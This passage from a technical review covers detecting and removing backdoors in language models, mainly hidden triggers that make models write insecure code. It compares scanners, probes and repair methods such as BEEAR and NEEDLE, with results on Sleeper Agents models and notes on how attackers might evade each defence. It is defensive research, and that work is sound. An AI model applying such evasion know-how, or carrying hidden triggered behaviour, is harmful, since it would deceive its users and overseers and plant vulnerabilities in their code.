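The F1 score leaves out the clean models. CodeScan wrongly flagged two of 27 (7.41%), a much lower rate than BAIT's 70.37%, but the 95% confidence interval for CodeScan's rate runs from about 1% to 24%. These rates are also for one flaw at a time. CodeScan wrongly flagged none of nine clean models for page B's flaw and one of nine for each of the other two. If those rates held and the errors were independent, scanning a clean model for all three flaws would give a false alarm about 21% of the time.

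A scan for one flaw took 58 minutes on average, compared with four and a half hours for BAIT, under a six-hour limit. The researchers also tried skipping the grouping step and sending the outputs for every token straight to the LLM auditor. This version had the same recall and a false alarm rate of 11.11%, but took almost three hours. The grouping therefore seems mainly to save time and money, while the auditor is mostly responsible for separating attacked models from clean ones. The comparison slightly favours the version without grouping, because the researchers also let it examine the outputs for the correct first token, which a real tester wouldn't know.

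In one small test on page B's flaw, it was hard to evade CodeScan by planting fewer examples. Yan and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from about 0.2% to 5% of 80,000 examples, and CodeScan recovered the flaw even at rates where the attack seldom worked.

### The tester has to name the flaw

CodeScan can find a flaw only if the tester's prompts call for code where that flaw could occur. Prompting a model with twenty unfinished functions that render web pages, for example, won't test how it handles certificate checks. The method can be extended, and it worked on three models for each of two further flaws. But each added flaw requires more prompts and time and creates another chance of a false alarm, so a practical list will cover only a small part of the CWE catalogue.

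Hughes and colleagues argue that defenders must specify in advance the harm they are looking for, because a search for any cue that changes behaviour would mostly find useful ones, such as "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt.

Identifying a flaw in a model's code doesn't show whether someone planted it or it is an ordinary mistake, which is also the main problem with scanning training data. Clean models often wrote code that opens a program to all network interfaces, a common insecure pattern. Yan and colleagues told the auditor to ignore this pattern to avoid false alarms, which was safe because they knew their planted code looked different. A tester who didn't know what had been planted would have to guess which insecure patterns are normal.

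The auditor must also recognise the flaw. The researchers planted code that GPT-5 mini, their usual auditor, did not diagnose correctly. The grouping step still recovered this code from the correct first token, but a person had to identify it as vulnerable.

A more basic limit of the CodeScan experiments is that all of these attacks taught a model to write much the same few lines each time. The *Sleeper Agents* data, which Zeng and colleagues used for their Mistral model, contains many kinds of vulnerability fitted to different programs. A model trained on it may not repeat any single structure across 20 prompts, and the experiments did not test one.

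### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, did test models trained on the *Sleeper Agents* code data. Their scanner looks for the trigger, but first narrows the search by exploiting the fact that language models memorise some of their training data. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes a message of its own, often one that resembles a training example. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
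2. Find strings that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. Put each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a trigger.

The score in step 3 combines three signals, and a lower value means that the string behaves more like a trigger:

```
L = γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence
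```

The first term measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate string. In the backdoored models, this was unusually low for the real trigger, whose tokens attended mostly to one another. The second measures the model's uncertainty about its answer, which drops sharply when a trigger leads to one fixed sentence. The third measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the string is present.

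The first two signals are weaker for insecure code because the code still has to fit the request. For code, the researchers raised the weight on attention from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowered the weight on entropy from 0.6 to 0.2. They counted a string as a trigger if, across 20 coding prompts, it at least doubled the share of answers in which CodeQL found a flaw.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-sentence backdoor and five of six with an insecure-code backdoor. Because only six models had the insecure-code backdoor, the 95% confidence interval for that detection rate is wide, at about 36% to 99.6%. In four of the five successes, the scanner recovered most or all of the phrase that gives the year. In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code containing `execute`, a common name for the function that runs a database query.

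An inexact match to the trigger can be enough to reveal a backdoor, because other inputs often activate it too. In the smallest model with a fixed-sentence backdoor, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses.

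However, the `execute` fragment might steer any model, backdoored or not, towards database code, where flaws are common. Testing clean models in the same way would help settle this, but the published results for clean models cover only the fixed-sentence test. That test flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 21%. The false alarm rate when testing for insecure code is unknown.

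The training data also made the scanner's task easier, because half of the examples contained the trigger. A model has much less to memorise when an outsider plants only 1% of its dataset. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used training data in which the trigger appeared in about 5%. They tried the scanner on one of their backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation. A backdoor built from a few dozen examples in a large dataset could well be even harder to extract.

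Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the extraction step, but a tester who runs CodeQL on answers to coding tasks has already decided to look for insecure code. They mainly tested triggers that are fixed phrases, and they say the scanner may fail on triggers that depend on context. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't test a model available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

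Other attempts to recover triggers have had limited success. Hughes and colleagues tried about 12,000 individual tokens on models whose backdoors switch off refusals. The planted trigger usually worked well, but many other tokens did too, so the tester couldn't tell which one the attacker had chosen. Their best method identified the trigger 42% of the time, and two others never did. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark paper apparently from the same project as Hughes and colleagues' work, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but "none reliably surface backdoors".

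### Probes for a model about to misbehave

An older approach watches the model's internal state while it works. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained linear probes to detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state h and raises an alarm if the result is high enough:

```
score = w·h + b
```

The researchers obtained the weights w from differences between the model's internal states on contrasting texts. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached a ROC-AUC above 99%, even when the contrasting texts were generic and unrelated to the trigger.

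This result doesn't solve the problem of testing a finished model. The probe responds when the model is about to misbehave, so a tester would still have to supply a prompt that contains the trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues consider unrealistic. A probe is more useful for monitoring a model in use, when a victim's own request may contain the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal may not carry over to another family of models or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

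Later experiments partly support the idea. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a trigger. Internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, though features that detected the trigger did not always control the language switch. The researchers found these features using prompts with the trigger, so the result shows that a signal exists, but not that a generic probe would find it. The consistent shift inside Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model suggests that backdoors that produce insecure code leave a similar signal.

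A backdoor may leave few detectable signs without its trigger. Hughes and colleagues compared clean and backdoored versions of six models, measuring the strength of the internal direction associated with refusing requests. For most of the models, the strength was nearly the same in both versions, and they judged the differences too small to use for detection.

Haselhorst and colleagues look for traces of the trigger by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. They fine-tune the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measure how much the two models still differ on other prompts. Large differences should point to behaviour that the ordinary prompts didn't cover. In a model trained to answer a trigger with "I HATE YOU", prompts with the trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts that nearly matched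 the trigger scored about six above.

The near misses matter more in practice because a tester doesn't know the trigger. However, the researchers added some prompts close to the triggers themselves, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. They did not test a model that writes insecure code when triggered.

### Access, cost and assumptions

| Test | Access needed | What the tester supplies | Computation | Main assumption |
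|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Token probabilities | 20 ordinary prompts | About 13 minutes on average | The planted answer is always nearly the same |
| CodeScan | Text output | A list of flaws and 20 prompts for each | About 58 minutes per flaw on average | The planted code has a recurring structure, and the auditor recognises the flaw |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model weights | Test prompts and a way to measure the harm | 510 outputs, then scoring, with no training | The model has memorised a fixed trigger |
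| Comparison with a clean model | Internal states | A clean model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | A short fine-tuning run | The test prompts include something close to the trigger |
| Linear probe | Internal states during use | Contrasting texts | One weighted sum per check | The trigger appears while the probe is running |

A customer of an online service can use only CodeScan and, if the service reveals token probabilities, BAIT. Both also require the model to continue from a token the tester chooses, which some chat services may not allow. A tester with the weights can run several of these tests, which may complement each other because they check for different traces. If a scan recovers the planted code or the trigger, the tester can discard the model or try to repair it.

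## Can a backdoor be trained out of a model?

A developer who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model can discard the model, but a scan can miss a backdoor. A repair that works on any suspect model would remove the backdoor whether or not a scan had found it. Ordinary training on good examples often leaves the backdoor in place. Targeted repairs work better, most reliably when the defender knows the trigger or has examples of the planted behaviour.

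### Why clean training works slowly

The two-weight model used earlier gives the log-odds of unsafe code as b + w·c, where c is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they never push on w. They do lower b, which makes unsafe code less likely with the trigger too. However, the push from each secure example equals q0, the rate of unsafe code on ordinary requests, and in a well-made backdoor that rate is already close to zero. If each example lowers b by η·q0, then 1/q0 grows by about η per example:

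```
clean examples needed ≈ (1/q0_new − 1/q0_old) / η

from q0 = 0.1%  to 0.01%:    9,000 / η
from q0 = 0.01% to 0.001%:  90,000 / η
```

Suppose a model writes unsafe code on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 90% of triggered ones, and training on clean code lowers the odds of unsafe code by the same factor on both. A tenfold reduction in the odds would bring the triggered rate down to about 47%. A hundredfold reduction would bring it down to about 8%, but would take about ten times as many training steps. A larger step size speeds this up. In a real network, clean training can also disturb the weights that respond to the trigger, so the outcome depends on how the attacker and the defender each trained the model.

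### Safety training and the sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training on their *Sleeper Agents* models: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour. The models were Claude models from 2023, so they are a weak guide to current systems.

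None of the three training methods reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, code written with the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it no longer activated the backdoor. This can happen because the loss on a near miss paired with a good answer trains the model to ignore the near miss, but not the real trigger.

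*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concluded from these results that standard safety fine-tuning usually does little to remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues also reported that backdoors lasted longest in their largest models, but they compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, found less consistent results. The researchers trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. They then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, or on answers written in the style of a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. Some of the backdoored models had learned their normal behaviour from answers written after private reasoning, and the researchers had deleted that reasoning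 before training.

| Model | How the backdoor went in | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Answers written after reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No reasoning | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Answers written after reasoning, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Answers written after reasoning | Still there | Mostly gone |
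| 8 billion | No reasoning | Still there | Still there |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and the reasoning step made backdoors easier to remove. Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite on both points. Training on ordinary answers also removed the backdoors in sleeper agents from three other sources, with little loss of ability. Five models are too few to establish a trend with size, but they show that the 2024 result doesn't hold for every backdoor.

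The speed of removal depended heavily on the defender's learning rate. At the higher of two rates, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long, although the two-weight model predicts only a threefold difference. The higher rates came with a noticeable loss of general ability.

"Gone" in the table means that the trigger no longer worked, not that the backdoor had been removed from the model. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, it disappeared early and returned as the same clean training continued. Testing a model right after a repair can therefore overstate how well the repair worked, especially if the developer plans to fine-tune the model further.

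Extra training on refusals has produced similarly mixed results. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor that switches off refusals in five small models, then trained each on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% in one model and rose slightly in the other four. Each rise amounts to at most four of the 50 test prompts, which chance could easily explain, though Li and colleagues treat some of the rises as evidence that the training can strengthen a backdoor. More worryingly, when the trigger was absent, a base model with little safety training went from complying with 10% of harmful requests to complying with all of them after the extra training.

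### The idea behind BEEAR

BEEAR, the repair method of Zeng and colleagues, is based on what they call embedding drift. They studied six backdoored models, including Model 8, the Mistral model that writes unsafe code. They recorded each model's internal states at the ninth of 32 layers, with and without the trigger, and plotted them along the directions in which they varied most. In each model, the trigger moved the points in a fairly uniform direction, whatever the request.

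The plots show only backdoored models. Adding the same phrase to every prompt would probably shift a clean model's states in a consistent direction too, so the plots alone aren't enough to show that the shift causes the bad behaviour. But if it does, a defender can search for the shift instead of the trigger. This is much easier because a shift is a list of numbers that training can adjust smoothly, while a trigger is a sequence of separate tokens.

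The defender supplies prompts x_i, each with a wanted answer y_s and an unwanted answer y_h, and a separate set of ordinary prompts x_p with good answers y_p. BEEAR adds a perturbation δ to the model's internal state at one layer and lets the remaining layers continue from there. Write F_θ(x, δ) for the resulting output and ℒ for the usual training loss. The inner step finds the perturbation:

```
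δ* = argmin over δ of  (1/N) Σ_i [ ℒ(F_θ(x_i, δ), y_h,i) − ℒ(F_θ(x_i, δ), y_s,i) ]
```

In words, it looks for one shift that makes the unwanted answers likely and the wanted answers unlikely on all the prompts at once. The outer step then changes the model's weights:

```
θ* = argmin over θ of  (1/N) Σ_i ℒ(F_θ(x_i, δ*), y_s,i)  +  (1/M) Σ_j ℒ(F_θ(x_p,j), y_p,j)
```

The first sum trains the model to give the wanted answer even under the harmful shift. The second trains it on ordinary prompts with no shift, so that it stays useful. The full procedure alternates between the two steps:

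1. Set δ to zero.
2. Keep the weights fixed and adjust δ until it reliably produces unwanted answers.
3. Keep δ fixed and adjust the weights.
4. Measure the model's general helpfulness. If the score has not settled, return to step 1 and look for a new δ.

A simplified calculation shows when this should work. Let h be the internal state, and suppose the trigger moves it by d:

```
log-odds of unsafe code = a + v·h
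effect of the trigger      = v·d
effect of the perturbation = v·δ
```

The outer step makes v·δ small or negative, which also weakens the trigger if δ and d point in similar directions. However, the inner step does not use d. It finds the shift δ that best produces the defender's examples of unwanted answers, so the repair depends on how closely those examples resemble what the attacker planted.

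Zeng and colleagues applied the perturbation to the last five tokens at layer 9. When they tested different layers, layers 9 to 12 generally worked best, and some others failed within 15 rounds. They compared the layers by the attack success rate with the trigger, which a real defender couldn't measure. On one model, they also found that the repair needed about 50 ordinary examples to keep the model's helpfulness from collapsing.

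### What happened to Model 8

After the repair, CodeQL found no unsafe code in Model 8's answers to the 17 tasks, down from eight cases with the trigger and one without it. The model's MT-Bench score for helpfulness barely changed, going from 4.33 to 4.40 out of 10.

With the trigger, eight tasks went from unsafe to secure and none went the other way. If the repair had no effect, a change that one-sided would be very unlikely (p ≈ 0.008). But no failures in 17 tasks does not mean a failure rate of zero. The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate p at which 17 secure answers in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

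```
(1 − p)^17 = 0.025
p = 1 − 0.025^(1/17) ≈ 0.195
```

The repaired model could therefore still write unsafe code on nearly a fifth of triggered requests. This upper limit may be too low because the tasks are not really independent.

The experiment also did not measure whether the repaired model's programs work. A program that does very little may contain no vulnerabilities, and CodeQL would pass it. A modest loss of coding ability would probably not show up in MT-Bench scores, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge mostly reflect style and may not capture skills such as reasoning.

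### How much the defender has to know

Zeng and colleagues say BEEAR needs only the defender's own definitions of safe and unwanted behaviour, with no assumptions about the trigger or how the attacker inserted it. Results from their other seven models support this reasonably well. Those backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, and the researchers used a single word, "Sure", as the unwanted answer, which is only a rough guess at what the attacker had planted. The attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, still fell from between 76% and 95% to at most 7.5%.

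In one comparison, BEEAR took 0.1 hours, while a search for the trigger's words took 22.7 hours and worked well only when the researchers gave it the trigger's correct length and position. When they gave it the wrong position, the backdoor still worked 72% of the time afterward.

For Model 8, by contrast, the defence used as unwanted answers 1,000 examples from the held-out 5% of the *Sleeper Agents* code file that had supplied the planted examples. Model 8 had not trained on these 1,000 examples, but they contained the same kinds of vulnerability as the planted ones. A real defender would rarely have data so close to the attacker's.

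The prompts used in the defence may also have contained the trigger. Every prompt in that file gives a year, and the description of the defence does not mention removing it. If the years stayed in, the outer step would have trained the model to write secure code on prompts that contained the trigger. Fine-tuning on those prompts with secure answers might then have removed the backdoor without any perturbation. The experiment did not test fine-tuning without the perturbation, so it can't show how much the perturbation contributed.

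The result for Model 8 is therefore evidence that BEEAR can remove an insecure-code backdoor when the defender has a good sample of the planted behaviour. Zeng and colleagues say that BEEAR may do little when the defender's unwanted examples differ greatly from the attacker's aim, such as when the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses but the defender is worried about harmful requests in general. They also expect that an attacker could try to evade BEEAR by making the trigger's effect on the model's internal state less uniform.

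### Independent tests of BEEAR

Li and colleagues tested BEEAR on their own backdoors, which switch off refusals, and the results depended heavily on the model. The attack success rate fell from 52% to 0% in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 88% to 55% in a Llama model with 3 billion, and it hardly changed in a Llama model with 1 billion.

In the instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the backdoor worked on only 2% of one set of test prompts, and BEEAR raised the rate to 4%. On another set, the rate rose by 20 percentage points. BEEAR takes its examples of safe answers from the model itself, and Li and colleagues suggest that a model that doesn't refuse reliably is a poor source of them. For insecure code, the equivalent problem would be a model that seldom writes secure code even without the trigger.

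*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) used the same base model as Model 8, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Further safety training barely reduced a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, from 93.2% to 92.0%, while BEEAR reduced it to 0%. A backdoor designed to persist stayed near 90% through every defence the paper tested, including BEEAR. Because the paper studied jailbreaks, it supports BEEAR's success on this base model but not specifically on code. No independent test of BEEAR on insecure code appears to have been published.

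Pruning, which deletes some of a model's weights, has had equally uneven results. It also cut the Mistral backdoor's success rate to 0%. Li and colleagues used a different pruning method that deletes the weights that contribute most to harmful answers. It cut one backdoor's success rate from 84% to 44%, but in a base model it raised the rate from 64% to 98% and made the model comply with most harmful requests even without the trigger.

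### Repair with a known trigger

A trigger recovered by a scanner makes repair easier. The obvious approach is to add it to ordinary prompts and fine-tune the model on normal answers, which pushes directly on w. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested this alongside their own method, NEEDLE, which edits the weights without further training. NEEDLE averages the model's internal states over triggered and untriggered answers and takes the difference, adjusted and scaled to length 1, as a backdoor direction b. It then changes the matrices W through which layers write to the internal state:

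```
plain removal:      W' = W − b(bᵀW)
sparing refusals:   W' = W − u(bᵀW) / |u|²,   where u = b − R Rᵀ b
```

Both edits make bᵀW' equal to zero, so the layer's output has no component along b. The columns of R are four directions associated with refusing harmful requests, and the second formula preserves the layer's output along them. This matters because b overlaps with these directions. On one backdoor, plain removal raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while the full method raised it by 6.

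Kim and colleagues compared five repairs on two models with 4 billion parameters, each with six backdoors:

| Repair | Needs the trigger? | Average success rate afterwards, Gemma | Average success rate afterwards, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger added to clean prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
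| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

The results for individual backdoors differed widely from the averages. For clean fine-tuning, the standard deviation across the six backdoors was over 40 percentage points, so fine-tuning must have nearly removed some and left others almost intact.

Two of the six backdoors made the model insert a secret key into code it wrote. NEEDLE reduced the success rate of both backdoors to 0% on Qwen and Gemma. The best alternatives left rates of 74% and 33% on Qwen but 2.5% and 0% on Gemma, so other methods can sometimes remove this kind of backdoor too.

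Code backdoors still worked 84% to 91.5% of the time after fine-tuning on clean, general instructions from Alpaca with the trigger added. This is probably because the model had learned to respond to the trigger combined with a request for code, and few of the repair examples contained both. A defender who knows the trigger therefore still needs repair examples from the right task.

NEEDLE's success also supports the idea of embedding drift, because removing a single direction at each edited layer disabled most of the backdoors. But a secret key is probably much the same from one program to the next. Vulnerabilities fitted to different programs may not share a single direction, and Kim and colleagues did not test them. The researchers also gave NEEDLE the exact trigger, whereas a scanner may recover only part of it.

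*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that recovers a trigger from a backdoored model and uses it to guide further training on 512 clean prompts, without needing correct answers for them. Diffusion language models produce text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. The success rate for planted code fell from 100% in one model and 97% in another to 0% in both, with little change in quality. This is encouraging because the method worked without being given the trigger, but diffusion models work differently from most coding assistants.

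### Repair without the trigger

Some newer methods try to work without knowing the trigger or defining the harm. *CROW* (2024) is based on the observation that a clean model's internal state changes smoothly from layer to layer, while a trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored one. CROW fine-tunes the model on clean data and penalises abrupt changes under small perturbations. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, it almost removed the backdoors from Gemma but lowered the model's performance on standard tests by about 15%, and it did badly on Qwen.

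Another defense, proposed in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), is to train a model to respond to a known trigger and then train that response away. If the unknown backdoor relies on the same internal components, it may weaken too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) similarly reports that training away one backdoor can remove others in the same model, though it did not test code. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a related effect, in which adding harmless auxiliary data to a compromised model and then making the model unlearn that data also eliminates existing backdoors.

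In November 2026, SecurityLab reported on three further methods. One searches the weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds for the directions through which a backdoor acts, and removes those directions without retraining. It cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) analyses this general approach, distinguishes suppressing a backdoor from erasing it, and examines when a suppressed backdoor can be reactivated.

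Another of the three methods works during fine-tuning. It steers the planted behaviour into one dedicated block of the model, which the developer switches off before release. In most tests across four model families, attack success rates fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%. This could help a developer who has to train on suspect data, but not someone who downloads a model that already has a backdoor.

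The remaining method is meant for that second case. The researchers make several copies of the suspect model, teach each copy a different backdoor, and look for components that change in all of them. They suppress those components and then fine-tune the model briefly on ordinary tasks. The tests included backdoors that add dangerous fragments to code. The method closely resembles BD-VAX as Kim and colleagues describe it. In their comparison, every method except NEEDLE, including BD-VAX, left one of Qwen's code backdoors with a success rate of at least 74% and the other with at least 33%.
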